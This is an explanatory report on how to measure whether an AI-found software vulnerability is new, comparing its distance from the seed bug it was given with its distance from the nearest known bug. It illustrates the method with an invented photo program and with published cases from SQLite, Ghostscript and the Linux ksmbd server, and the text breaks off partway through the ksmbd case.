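# Two distances for an AI-found software vulnerability: from the bug it was given and from the nearest known bug

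## Known bugs, starting points and what distance means

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to harm the people who run it. AI systems now search code for such flaws, often starting from a designated seed, which is a known bug or recent code change that an engineer shows the system when asking it to find similar bugs. If the system reports a vulnerability, we call it the found bug and can measure its distance from earlier bugs in two ways. Seed distance is how much the found bug differs from the designated seed. Nearest-known distance is how much it differs from the most similar bug in the reference set, a stated collection of bugs that count as known on a stated date. The two distances can differ because a found bug that barely resembles the seed may closely resemble another bug that was already public. Both distances require a clear definition of what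 counts as one bug and what makes two bugs alike.

### Faults, fixes and crashes

The main public register of vulnerabilities is the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each gets an identifier, such as CVE-2020-15999, and a public entry, the CVE record, so that people discussing a bug can be sure they mean the same one. Software makers, open-source projects and research teams, among others, assign the identifiers, and the rules leave them much of the judgement about where one vulnerability ends and the next begins. However, the rules do specify that if a buffer overflow happens only when an integer overflow happens, the pair should count as a single vulnerability.

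A patch is the code change that removes a flaw. In an open-source project, it usually arrives as a commit, with a short message and a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. Some patches never get a CVE record. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, describe a flaw that SonicWall fixed in its remote-access appliances in March 2024 without a CVE number. Such repairs, called silent fixes, are one reason the CVE list is smaller than the set of bugs with public patches.

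A proof of concept is an input or small program that shows a defect is real, usually by crashing the software. The place where the software crashes, called the crash site, is often a poor guide to the root cause, which is the operation or assumption that somebody has to correct. Take an invented photo program that reads a title and an author's name from an image file, which also states the length of each. The functions `read_title` and `read_author` each pass the stated length to a shared copying routine without checking that the text will fit in the space set aside for it. When a title is too long, the program crashes inside the copying routine, but the root cause is the missing length check in `read_title`. If the developers add that check, an author's name that is too long will still crash the program at the same line, because the missing check in `read_author` is a second defect.

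This happens in real code too. In pjsip, a communications library, a decoder compared the declared length of a message field with the bytes remaining but did not count the field's 4-byte header, and the program crashed in a copy operation three function calls deeper. For *RootSink*, Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026) collected such cases in C and C++ and reproduced 1,954 crashes. In half of them, the developers fixed the bug without changing the file where the program crashed. The sample is skewed towards bugs that automated testing can trigger, so the share may be different for software in general.

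Crash reports can lead a reviewer to count one defect several times or to merge separate defects. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a bug-finding benchmark, identifies a crash by its fault type and up to three function names, and accepts that one defect reached along different paths may be counted more than once. Because two defects can crash in the same place, the root-cause review in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) treats a shared crash site as insufficient and looks for a shared cause, such as the same missing check.

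Even the root cause is partly a matter of opinion. Sijwali and colleagues took 53 places where one piece of the developers' fix had stopped the crash on its own, and asked two raters whether each place was the defect. One rater said yes for 68% of them and the other for 92%. Neither was a security specialist, which may account for some of the gap, but any distance that depends on root causes is subject to this kind of disagreement.

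### Looking for the next one like it

Variant analysis means starting from a fixed bug and looking for others that resemble it. Strictly, a variant is a separate defect that shares a root cause or faulty pattern with a known one. In the photo program, a reviewer who reads the patch to `read_title` and then checks every other function that trusts a stated length will soon reach `read_author`. Stone (2022), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, also counts a closer audit of the affected component as variant analysis, along with changes to a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program generated inputs) to learn why it missed the bug. She puts root-cause analysis before all of this, which makes sense because a reviewer who mistakes the copying routine for the fault will search for the wrong pattern.

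The practice works because fixes are often narrow. In one case Stone lists, a flaw in an iOS display component, the developers had checked that a size stayed below a maximum but had not checked a minimum. In a Windows case, the patch blocked the route the proof of concept took but did not fix the root cause.

The best-known numbers come from counts of zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) traced 6 of the 24 zero-days from 2020 to closely related public bugs. For the first half of 2022, she counted at least 9 of 18. In July 2023, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported 17 of 41, or just over 40%, for the full year. By then the work had moved to Google's Threat Analysis Group from Project Zero, which started the series and is commonly credited with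 the full-year figure.

The variant share is from 2022 and should be cited with that date. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, but they broke these down by product, vendor, flaw type and attacker, so their data doesn't update the share. The 2022 count is also based on a loose definition of "variant". At least two of the 17 were old bugs that came back after a later change undid the patch, which is closer to the same defect returning than to a related one appearing. Google offered several explanations for the rise since 2020, including that defenders had got better at recognizing variants.

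Two further cautions apply to using the figure to justify an AI search. First, it measures how many exploited bugs had a known relative, but a searcher with a seed would like to know how many known bugs have an undiscovered one. Second, the analysts worked backwards from each exploited bug to an earlier public one. In this report's terms, they were estimating nearest-known distance, so the figure doesn't show which bug the attackers started from, if any.

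### How a starting point reaches an AI system

The simplest seed is a commit message with its diff. Google Project Zero used this form for Big Sleep, an AI agent developed with Google DeepMind. The team gathered recent commits to the database engine SQLite, removed the trivial and documentation-only ones by hand, and asked the agent to review the current code for related issues that might remain unfixed. The team argued that starting from a known bug removes much of the ambiguity, which made the task a better fit for the language models of the time than an open-ended search. The filter did not require a commit to be a security fix, so a seed may not be a vulnerability. The seed also does not determine what the agent finds, since the SQLite bug that Big Sleep found was only loosely related to the commit in its prompt.

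A published advisory gives the system more information. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "reference vulnerability", a disclosed case with its affected version and the path from untrusted input to dangerous operation. Its system, INFRASCOPE, extracts features of the case that could recur elsewhere, such as the triggering condition and the missing guard, and then ranks the parts of another project by how closely their function matches that of the affected modules. With 8 reference vulnerabilities and 20 target projects, it reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Across that test and a separate case study, the paper reports over 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 11 of them acknowledged and 4 with CVE numbers at the time of writing.

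Benchmarks supply a starting point as part of the task. In the repair task of Sijwali and colleagues, for example, the system receives a crashing input and a crash report, while the fix is removed from the project's history. A system directed at one bug may still trigger a different one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* compared crashes that systems had produced with the intended reference bug and found that some were other defects.

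Some systems get no designated seed. An agent of the kind that *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes reads the code, forms its own hypotheses about what might be wrong and tests them, sometimes with help from a fuzzer. Without a designated seed, only the nearest-known distance can be measured. Such an agent may still come across known bugs on its own, for instance while checking whether a flaw in a library affects the program that uses it.

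### A working scale

Judging whether one bug is nearer than another requires a scale, and the field has no accepted standard. The six steps below illustrate one possible scale. Each example compares the missing length check in `read_title` with another bug.

| Step | What the two bugs share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same defect | A second report of the missing check in `read_title` |
| 1 | Copied faulty code, or part of a fault that the fix left open | `read_author`, if a programmer pasted it from `read_title` |
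| 2 | The same faulty assumption in different code | `read_author`, if someone wrote it independently and also trusted the stated length |
| 3 | The same component, with a different fault | `read_title` goes on using a piece of memory after releasing it |
| 4 | The same broad weakness class only | An unrelated audio player writes past the end of a buffer because a loop runs once too often |
| 5 | Nothing | A web shop shows one customer another customer's invoices |

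A report at step 0 is a duplicate, because one minimal fix repairs both the reported bug and the known one. Steps 1 and 2 are variants. Whether `read_author` is at step 1 or step 2 depends only on the history of the code.

Published pairs of bugs provide examples for the middle of the table. In JScript, Internet Explorer's old scripting engine, the component that reclaims unused memory failed to track certain variables. Microsoft patched one instance in 2019, but Stone recounts that the original proof of concept still worked afterwards (step 0) and that the same failure was present in a neighbouring callback the first patch had not covered (step 1). The main example in Dong and colleagues illustrates step 2. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two separate tools for training language models, both load a model file from a user-supplied path without a safety check. LLaMA-Factory does this through ordinary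 function calls and ms-swift by issuing a command, so a search for matching code could easily miss the bug in ms-swift.

People start to disagree at step 3. In 2014 and 2020, researchers reported buffer overflows in the same function of the font library FreeType. The first came from a size calculation that overflowed, and the second from image dimensions truncated from 32 bits to 16. That looks like two faults in one component, but the developers fixed the 2020 bug by moving the 2014 check earlier and applying it to the original dimensions. A reader who gives weight to that fix could defend a closer step. Stone lists the two bugs as variants. She concedes that one could argue the older bug in another pair, from Chrome's media code for Android, is not a variant.

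Step 4 refers to classes of bug, which are usually taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue with entries such as "out-of-bounds read". Sharing a class is weak evidence that two bugs are closely related. In the collection of Sijwali and colleagues, 750 records run from a failure of input validation to an out-of-bounds read. Dong and colleagues therefore want a description narrower than a CWE class but more portable than a signature tied to one project, which is roughly the level of step 2.

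Others draw these lines differently. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of training models to detect vulnerabilities, uses a grading rubric under which two similar bugs in different locations do not have exactly the same root cause. Under that rubric, `read_title` and `read_author` have different root causes, though many practitioners of variant analysis would say they share one. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs found by coding agents, instructs its duplicate judge to treat two different defects in one function as distinct, which matches the gap between steps 0 and 3. None of these conventions is wrong for its purpose, but a distance is hard to interpret unless its author says which one it follows.

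The order of steps 3 and 4 is also debatable. A shared component probably matters more to someone who wants to know whether reading the old bug would have led a reviewer to the new one. The Big Sleep team remarks that understanding one bug in a codebase often leads a researcher to other problems there. Someone who cares whether the mistake is of a new kind would put the weakness class first. If a pair meets both descriptions, as the FreeType bugs do, the lower number applies.

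The steps are ordinal, so the gap between 1 and 2 need not equal the gap between 4 and 5. A found bug at step 4 from its seed and step 1 from its nearest known bug is closer to the known bug, but not "three steps" closer, and an average step over a batch of findings has no clear meaning. The scale can only rank distances, but that is enough to identify the nearest known bug, or several if they tie.

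## How the two distances relate, and why a claim must name its reference bug

Write b for the found bug, s for the designated seed and K for the reference set. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two bugs on whichever scale the person making a claim has chosen. Seed distance is d(b, s). Nearest-known distance, written D(b, K), is the smallest distance from b to any member of K:

D(b, K) = min d(b, k), over every k in K

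K must exclude the new report, because otherwise every found bug would be at distance 0 from the nearest known bug. An earlier report of the same defect does belong in K, and the resulting distance of 0 correctly marks the found bug as a duplicate. If K is empty, there is no nearest known bug. Mathematicians usually set the distance to an empty set at infinity, but that convention would let someone misleadingly call a bug infinitely novel without comparing it with any other.

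### What a known seed settles

Suppose the seed is a member of K, for instance because it has a CVE record. Then d(b, s) is one of the numbers in the minimum, and a minimum can't be larger than any of its numbers. Therefore:

D(b, K) ≤ d(b, s), whenever s is in K

If the seed distance is small, the found bug is close to a known bug, and further searching cannot change that. A large seed distance only sets an upper limit on the nearest-known distance. At step 5, that limit is the top of the scale, so it doesn't exclude any value.

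So a vulnerability that is far from the seed may still be close to another known bug. Distance from the seed rules out only one candidate, and there can be many others. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the reliability study mentioned earlier, reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities.

### Four combinations

The seed distance doesn't measure how close the found bug is to any other known bug. The nearest-known distance is the smaller of the seed distance and the distance from the found bug to the closest other known bug. Steps 0 to 2 (duplicates and variants) count as near, and steps 3 to 5 count as far. In every row below, an engineer gives the system the public fix for the missing length check in `read_title`, from the invented photo program, and K contains that bug and one other.

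| Found bug | Seed distance | The other known bug | Distance to it | Nearest-known distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_caption`, written separately, also trusts the stated length | 2 (near) | `read_author`, written separately, trusts it too | 2 (near) | 2 |
| The same `read_caption` bug | 2 (near) | A web shop shows one customer another's invoices | 5 (far) | 2 |
| The sharing page opens private albums to strangers | 5 (far) | The comments page, from which a programmer pasted the code, lacks the same permission check | 1 (near) | 1 |
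| The same sharing-page bug | 5 (far) | An audio player writes past the end of a buffer | 5 (far) | 5 |

The second row shows a successful variant hunt when the seed has no other public relatives. The third and fourth rows have the same found bug and seed distance. Only the public record differs, so the nearest-known distance is 1 in the third row and 5 in the fourth. Someone who knows only the seed distance can't tell these two cases apart.

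A real finding can be close to its seed and still be new. Dong and colleagues define a variant only relative to a chosen reference vulnerability. The untrusted input and the dangerous operation must be of the same kinds as in the reference, and the path between them must preserve what triggers the reference bug, though the implementation may differ. They also call their system's findings zero-days. A variant can be a zero-day because the term means, roughly, that nobody had reported that particular defect. The paper mentions more than 17 SQL injection variants (places where input can alter a database command) in different database modules of one project, llama_index. If several of those were public, a system that started from one and found another would be in the first row.

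### Seeds that are not known bugs

No row has a found bug that is near its seed and far from every known bug. If the seed s is in K, the set of known bugs, the nearest-known distance can't exceed the seed distance, so when the nearest-known distance is at least 3, the seed distance is too. Such a row is possible only if s is outside K.

This can happen when the seed bug is private. Suppose the photo program's developers find the missing check in `read_title`, record it only in an internal tracker, and show the system their unpublished fix. The system then finds the same omission in `read_caption`. If K holds only public bugs and the closest is the web shop's, the seed distance is 2 and the nearest-known distance is 5. The developers could truthfully say that nothing like the new bug was public, even though their prompt had given the system most of the answer.

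The other way is through an ordinary code change. If the prompt shows the commit that first added `read_caption`, the seed itself contains the faulty line, though nobody had recorded a bug there. The working scale measures the distance between two bugs, so measuring from a commit takes some judgement about which code and assumptions the commit touches.

Big Sleep's SQLite discovery shows the difficulty. The seed commit changed how SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables, which are tables whose contents a piece of code supplies on request. Judging by the agent's summary, the old code risked slow queries or wrong results, which are not obviously security problems. The bug Big Sleep found was in a function that didn't handle -1, a special value in a field that otherwise holds a column number. Google Project Zero calls this bug "only loosely related" to the commit, which describes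 the seed distance. If the commit isn't in K, that description doesn't even give an upper limit on the nearest-known distance.

The post doesn't name a nearest known bug, but the team knew of one candidate. They chose SQLite after another group, Team Atlanta, found a null-pointer dereference (a fault in which the program follows an address that points nowhere) there earlier that year. That bug belongs in the comparison even if it turns out to be quite unlike the one Big Sleep found.

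### Removing one known bug

The next example has a larger reference set. The found bug is again a missing length check in `read_caption`, but this time a programmer created the function by copying `read_author`. The designated seed is a bug in the photo program's printing code.

| Known bug | Distance from the found bug |
|---|---|
| The seed: a loop in the printing code runs once too often and writes past a buffer | 4 |
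| `read_author` lacks the same length check | 1 |
| `read_title`, written separately, lacks it too | 2 |
| `read_caption` goes on using a piece of memory after releasing it | 3 |
| A web shop shows one customer another's invoices | 5 |

The seed distance is 4. The nearest-known distance is 1, and the nearest known bug is the one in `read_author`.

Suppose a reviewer then notices that the `read_author` bug became public a week after K's cutoff date and removes it from K. The nearest known bug is now `read_title`, so the nearest-known distance rises to 2, while the seed distance stays at 4. If the reviewer also removes `read_title`, the nearest-known distance rises to 3 and the found bug changes from near to far, even though the system, its prompt and the bug haven't changed. Removing only the seed from the original five bugs would change neither distance.

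Adding bugs to K can lower the nearest-known distance but never raise it. Two teams can therefore search separate collections and keep the smaller of their results. If the individual comparisons are right, a reviewer who overlooks a bug in K may overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. An overestimate makes the finding look newer than it is.

### Searching from the found bug

Searching around the seed for known relatives of a found bug can go badly wrong, as some geometry shows. An engineer may search there because the seed's advisory and patch are already at hand.

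Many numerical measures of distance obey the triangle inequality, which is the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the seed, the found bug and any known bug k, it gives:

d(b, s) ≤ d(b, k) + d(k, s)

Suppose distances run from 0 to 1, the found bug is 0.8 from the seed, and a known bug is 0.1 from the found bug. By the triangle inequality, 0.8 − 0.1 ≤ d(k, s) ≤ 0.8 + 0.1, so the known bug is between 0.7 and 0.9 from the seed. A reviewer who reads only the bugs within 0.5 of the seed will miss it. To be sure of catching every bug within 0.1 of the found bug, the reviewer would have to search out to 0.9 from the seed, which covers most of the scale, but only out to 0.1 from the found bug.

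Jaccard distance is one measure that satisfies the rule. A reviewer lists each bug's features, such as "trusts a stated length" or "copies into a fixed space", divides the number of features two bugs share by the number that appear in either, and subtracts the result from 1. Say the found bug has 9 features. The known bug has the same 9 and one more, so they share 9 of 10 and the distance is 0.1. The seed also has 9 features and shares 3 of them with the found bug, out of 15 that appear in either, so the distance is 0.8. If the known bug's extra feature also belongs to the seed, the known bug and the seed share 4 of 15, a distance of about 0.73. If it doesn't, they share 3 of 16, a distance of about 0.81. Both results fall between 0.7 and 0.9, the range the rule allows.

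Not every measure behaves this way. Some tools turn descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare the directions in which they point using a score called cosine similarity. One minus that score can break the triangle inequality. (The angle between the two directions obeys it.)

The working scale also violates the triangle inequality. Suppose a programmer copies the unchecked lines from `read_title` into an audio player, and the copy is the found bug. The known bug is the original in `read_title`, at step 1 from the found bug. The seed is a different fault in `read_title` that shows the titles of hidden photos to people without permission, so it is at step 3 from the known bug. The seed and the found bug share nothing, which puts them at step 5. That is more than 1 + 3, so the 0.7 calculation doesn't work for step numbers.

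Different measures may give different nearest neighbours, but the search should still start from the found bug b, because D(b, K) is defined by distances from b. The triangle inequality only limits how far off a search around the seed can be.

Public vulnerability records are designed for this kind of comparison. The CVE Program's *Key Details Phrasing*, a guide to writing CVE descriptions, says that one purpose of a description is to let people determine that a vulnerability is not already in the CVE corpus. It warns that someone who leaves out key details may be unable to make the match later. Its templates have places for the product, component, root cause and attacker, among other things, but not for the bug that led the finder to the vulnerability, which isn't needed for a comparison with the corpus.

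A search from the found bug also works when there is no seed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found in the video library FFmpeg. A table used a special number to mean that no slice of the picture owned a position, but a real slice could end up with the same number. A reviewer who starts from this flaw and searches for faults involving special values could reach Big Sleep's SQLite bug, which was public by then. In both programs, the code treats a special value as an ordinary one. But FFmpeg does so only when a real slice has reached the special number, so reviewers could disagree about whether the two bugs share a faulty assumption (step 2) or only a broad class of memory error (step 4).

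### Which question each distance answers

Seed distance measures how far the system moved from the bug it was given. This is useful for deciding whether the tool needs a good starting point, or whether engineers should spend time choosing one. Nearest-known distance measures how much was new to the public record, which matters to someone asking whether a careful reading of existing advisories would have led people to the flaw anyway.

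In the third row of the four combinations, the sentence "The system found a vulnerability unrelated to the bug it was given" is true, because the sharing page's missing permission check has nothing to do with the length check in `read_title`. This is enough for a reader who wants to know how the system uses hints, but one interested in the public record will probably take "unrelated" to mean "new". In fact, a programmer had pasted the fault from a page whose bug was already public. More detail about the seed wouldn't correct the mistake. That reader needs the name of the other bug, as in "unrelated to the `read_title` bug it was given, but copied from the known bug in the comments page".

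Words such as "unrelated", "new" and "unique" compare a bug with something else, and they are ambiguous if the writer doesn't say what. Readers then supply their own comparison. Some research does state the comparison. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models submitted 334 reports, of which 248 counted as "unique within the reporting model", 28 were valid duplicates and 58 failed review. "Within the reporting model" means that each report was compared with the same model's other reports. Two models could find the same flaw and each get credit, so there may be fewer than 248 distinct flaws. The label also doesn't show that a flaw was missing from the public record. Shortening the result to "248 unique bugs" would leave out what the reports were compared with, and readers could miss both limits.

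*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether other systems can rediscover vulnerabilities that an AI analyser found first. A report earns credit only if it identifies the particular CVE, so readers know which bug the result refers to and that the required distance is 0. Reporting a different flaw earns nothing, even if the flaw is real and in the same file or of the same class. That is sensible for a rediscovery test, but readers can learn little about novelty from the results.

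Wang and colleagues' experiment produced both kinds of claim. They asked agents to reproduce a specific known bug, and some of the proofs of concept crashed versions of the program in which developers had already patched that bug. From these cases the team identified 17 inadequate patches (18 in the paper's abstract) and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities. An inadequate patch is a finding about the bug the agent was given, so the seed distance is small. A previously unknown vulnerability is one that was missing from the record of known bugs, which means only that its nearest-known distance is more than 0. Each of the 10 could still be closely related to the given bug, to some other public bug or to neither.

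A claim must also state what hints the agent received. At the benchmark's lowest level, the agent receives only the code and no bug, so calling a vulnerability "unrelated to the bug it was given" means little. Higher levels add a description of the bug, then a record of the function calls leading to the crash, then the patch and the repaired code.

The word "zero-day" is just as loose. In the counts discussed earlier, Google uses it for flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Anthropic uses it for flaws the software's developers didn't know about, and Carlini and colleagues use it for bugs not previously known to exist. They argue that such a bug can't have been in the training corpus, so the model's discovery "must be genuine". This rules out the model having memorised the same bug, but not the existence of a public bug at step 1 or 2, which could well have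 been in the corpus. Carlini and colleagues themselves credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

New bugs can have long-known causes. FreeBSD's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) describes a routine that copies part of a network packet into a buffer without checking that the buffer is large enough. A reviewer could reasonably place this bug at step 2 from the invented bug in `read_title`.

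Patent examiners deal with a similar problem. Under *Chapter VII* of the European Patent Office's guidelines, the examiner compares an invention with the closest prior art and uses the difference to work out what technical problem the invention solves. The applicant may not have known of that prior art when filing, and the problem may turn out less ambitious than the one in the application. Case law described in the EPO's *The technical problem* calls the applicant's version the "subjective" problem and the revised one the "objective" problem. It may also allow an applicant to restate the problem when closer prior art emerges. A designated seed is somewhat like the prior art the applicant had in mind. It explains where the work began, but the examiner measures the contribution from the closest prior art. The analogy stops there, because examiners also judge whether the step was obvious, and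 neither distance measures that.

### Would one novelty score do?

A single number would help people who have to sort thousands of findings, but the simplest ways of combining the two distances just return one of them. When the seed is in K, the nearest-known distance is never larger than the seed distance, so the minimum is always the nearest-known distance and the maximum is always the seed distance.

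Averaging the two distances can give the same score to very different findings. A bug 0.8 from its seed and 0.1 from the nearest known bug scores 0.45, even though it closely resembles a public bug. A bug 0.1 from a private seed and 0.8 from anything public also scores 0.45, though it resembles only the hint the system was given. Excluding private seeds doesn't solve the problem, because a bug 0.5 from a public seed and 0.4 from the nearest known bug has the same score and is much less like anything public than the first bug is.

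Changing the weights only changes which findings tie. A reader who cares about the public record would give the seed distance no weight, and one who cares about the hint would give it all the weight, so each is better served by a single distance than by the combined score.

A combined score can still help a team decide what to look at first. Dong and colleagues choose which projects to inspect by averaging five similarity measures with equal weights, and normally keep projects that score at least 0.5. If the score is a poor guide, the search may waste effort or miss a target, but nobody has to treat the score as a measure of how new a bug is. A team could sort its findings the same way, provided its report still gave both distances and named both bugs.

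A score that averages the two distances can't be calculated for systems without a seed. Carlini and colleagues in effect asked their model to find a vulnerability in the program, and directed each copy to a different file. A file is a hint about where to look, but it isn't a bug or a code change, so these findings have no seed distance. They could still be compared with Big Sleep's by nearest-known distance, if someone measured it for both against the same reference set.

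## Find out which starting point the system actually used

A system may start from a different bug than the one in its prompt. It can ignore the commit an engineer shows it, or come across an old fix that nobody mentioned. A reviewer should therefore keep separate entries for the designated seed, which the prompt supplies, and the seed actually used, which is the bug or change the system reasoned from according to its record. The record is the log of the run, including what the system wrote, the files and commits it opened, and the commands it ran with their output.

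The second entry can also put an upper limit on the nearest-known distance. If the seed actually used is in the reference set K, the nearest-known distance can't be larger than the distance between that seed and the found bug, as with a designated seed. This works even for a run without a designated seed, provided the log records which known bug the system worked from.

### Reading the prompt and the log

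The first step is to list everything in the prompt that points to a known bug. CVE numbers, advisories and diffs are easy to spot. Less obvious pointers include an instruction to look for one type of fault, the choice of one file out of hundreds, or an old bug number in a code comment. The list should also include anything the system could look up itself, in the project's commit history or on the web, for example.

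Next, the analyst goes through the log and notes each bug, commit and advisory the system consulted, and at which step. The analyst then finds where the successful hypothesis first appears, which is the earliest statement that names the faulty operation or assumption, or comes close enough for the next test to expose it. Anything the system opened only after that step can't have suggested the idea, however similar it looks. Finally, the analyst records the two seeds separately, each with its distance from the found bug.

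Suppose the designated seed is the photo program's printing bug, in which a loop runs once too often. At step 4 of the log, the system reads the printing code and finds nothing. At step 9, it opens the fix for the missing length check in `read_author`. At step 11, it writes that `read_caption`, which a programmer copied from `read_author`, may lack the same check, and it does. At step 15, while drafting its report, it looks up the `read_title` bug. The designated seed is at distance 4 from the `read_caption` bug, and the seed actually used, the `read_author` bug, is at distance 1. The `read_title` bug is neither kind of seed, because the system looked it up after it had already suspected `read_caption`. Someone who saw only the prompt and the result might think the system had leapt from a loop error to a missing length check.

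### Several seeds, no seed or no log

If a team gives each run a different seed, the designated seed for a found bug is the one from the run that found it. The team should also say how many other seeds it tried. If one prompt contains several seeds, the log may show which one the system worked from. If the log doesn't show this, the reviewer should give the range of distances from the found bug to all the seeds in the prompt. Picking the closest seed afterwards makes the link look stronger than it is, because a long list is likely to contain something similar by chance. If each of 20 seeds independently had a 5% chance of resembling the found bug, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

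If the prompt has no seed, the entry for the seed distance is "none" rather than 5, because step 5 means that somebody compared two bugs and found nothing in common. The log still needs reading, because the system may have found a seed of its own.

Without a log, the seed the system actually used is "unknown", even when the prompt contains a designated seed. A strong resemblance between two bugs doesn't show that the system derived one from the other. The prompt, the team's own account and the dates of fixes can narrow the possibilities, but they can't show that the system used no seed.

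For three published discoveries, the procedure gives these entries:

| Discovery | Designated seed | Seed actually used | Where the successful hypothesis appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, SQLite, 2024 | Commit 1976c3f7 | The same commit | The general area early on, the exact fault only after a crash |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Ghostscript, 2026 | None | A security fix in the project's history | After the model had read that fix |
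| o3, Linux ksmbd, 2025 | None | Unknown | Not shown, because only the final report is public |

### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep found a vulnerability in SQLite in autumn 2024 using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which later models have long since overtaken. The case is still useful because Google Project Zero published extracts from the log. The successful run started from commit 1976c3f7, a large change whose purpose isn't immediately obvious.

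The fault is a small one in `seriesBestIndex`, the planning function for SQLite's `generate_series` virtual table. When someone searches a virtual table, SQLite passes the planning function the number of the column that each search condition applies to. Column numbers start at 0, and -1 stands for the row identifier. `seriesBestIndex` subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in a short array, which is valid only if the result is 0, 1 or 2. For the row identifier, the result is -2, so the function writes to memory in front of the array. The developers had written an assertion for this, a check that stops a test build when a condition fails, but release builds leave it out. The team gave the agent a build with assertions switched on, which belongs in the reviewer's notes as help the agent received, although it doesn't point to any known bug.

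According to the log, the agent first summarized the seed commit. It guessed that a vulnerability would most likely involve how two functions, `allocateIndexInfo` and `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`, handle search conditions, because the commit had changed how SQLite looks conditions up there. It then tried to adapt the test that came with the commit, but the test needed an extension missing from the team's build, so the agent looked for another virtual table and chose `generate_series`. Running `whereLoopAddVirtualOne` on that table led to `seriesBestIndex`, where the program crashed. The agent had been vague about what it was looking for until the crash, and explained only afterward that -1 was the cause.

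The designated seed and the seed actually used are therefore the same commit, but the system got only the general area from that commit and found the fault through the crash. This fits the team's phrase "only loosely related". The pair would be at step 3 if virtual-table planning counts as one component. If `generate_series` counts as a separate component, the pair could be as high as step 5, since a wrong lookup and a write outside an array have little in common.

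The missing extension forced the agent to change tables, but it may not have been necessary for the discovery. The team says the model commonly went straight to `generate_series` when writing tests, so the agent might have used it anyway.

Team Atlanta's null-pointer bug was neither kind of seed, since the Big Sleep team mentions only the commit message and the diff when describing the prompt. The bug belongs in the notes on how the Big Sleep team chose its target. However, the published extracts skip some steps, so outsiders can't rule out that the agent read about another bug during the run.

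### Claude Opus 4.6 and Ghostscript

In a February 2026 post for the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe a search in which they gave the model no bug to start from. It had the current code of open-source projects, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions on how to use those tools. One of the targets was Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files.

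The model first tried fuzzing Ghostscript and then read through its code, but found nothing significant. It then searched the project's commit history and soon found a commit that looked like a security fix. Cyber Security News describes the commit as a change to bounds checking in font handling. Bounds checking makes sure that a program stays within the memory set aside for a task. The model worked out what the commit had changed, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one without the protection. Finally, it built a file that crashed Ghostscript, which confirmed the bug.

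The entry for the designated seed is "none", and the entry for the seed actually used is the security fix. The model found the bug without special instructions but with help from a known bug. The team discloses this by listing the study of past fixes among the model's methods.

The second entry depends on the order of events, which second-hand accounts can make unclear. In Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, the model discovers the flaw and then checks whether a similar one exists elsewhere. In the team's own account, the model discovered the flaw by searching for similar bugs.

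The found bug is at step 1 or step 2 from the fix, depending on which part of the program should have made the check. If the shared function should have made it, there was a single fault with several ways to reach it, and the developers blocked only one. The found bug is then at step 1, because it is part of the fault they were fixing. If each caller has to check before calling, as in the photo program, the second caller has its own defect. That is step 2, or step 1 if a programmer copied one caller from the other.

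The repair for the new bug may show how the developers saw it. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, identifies what appears to be the relevant commit, 4e392a82, which refers to a non-public bug report. If that commit puts a check inside the shared function, step 1 fits better. If it only adds a check to the second caller, step 2 fits better, as long as nobody copied the code. A reviewer who hasn't compared the two commits should write "1 or 2". Either way, the found bug is a variant, and its nearest-known distance is at most 2 if K includes public code changes such as this fix.

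Two other bugs from the same post help show the difference between a seed and general knowledge. In OpenSC, a smart-card program, fuzzing and manual reading had again failed, so the model searched for calls that programmers often get wrong. It found several consecutive uses of `strcat`, a C function that joins pieces of text without checking that the result will fit. In CGIF, an image library, it found that the code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. The post doesn't link either discovery to a particular earlier bug, so the seed actually used is "none shown". Knowing that `strcat` is risky doesn't count as a seed because that knowledge comes from many bugs, so there is no single bug to measure from.

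### o3 and the Linux file server

ksmbd is a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, a security researcher describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on it in 2025. He had already found one vulnerability there by hand, CVE-2025-37778, and used it as a benchmark. When he gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code around that bug, it found the bug in 8 of 100 runs. He then supplied the code for all of the server's commands, about 12,000 lines, and o3 found it in only 1 of 100. Among the output of the other runs was a report of a bug he hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899.

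Both bugs are use-after-free faults, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Both involve the same object, a session's record of its logged-in user. The first bug is in the code for Kerberos, a login system. When a client logs in again on a valid session, that code releases the old user record but keeps its address. This is safe only if the next function installs a new record or nothing uses the old one, and neither is guaranteed.

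The second bug is in the code that logs a user off. That code avoids the first mistake by clearing the address after it releases the record, but it can release the record while another connection is still using it. Two connections can share a session, and one may be in the middle of a request when the other logs off.

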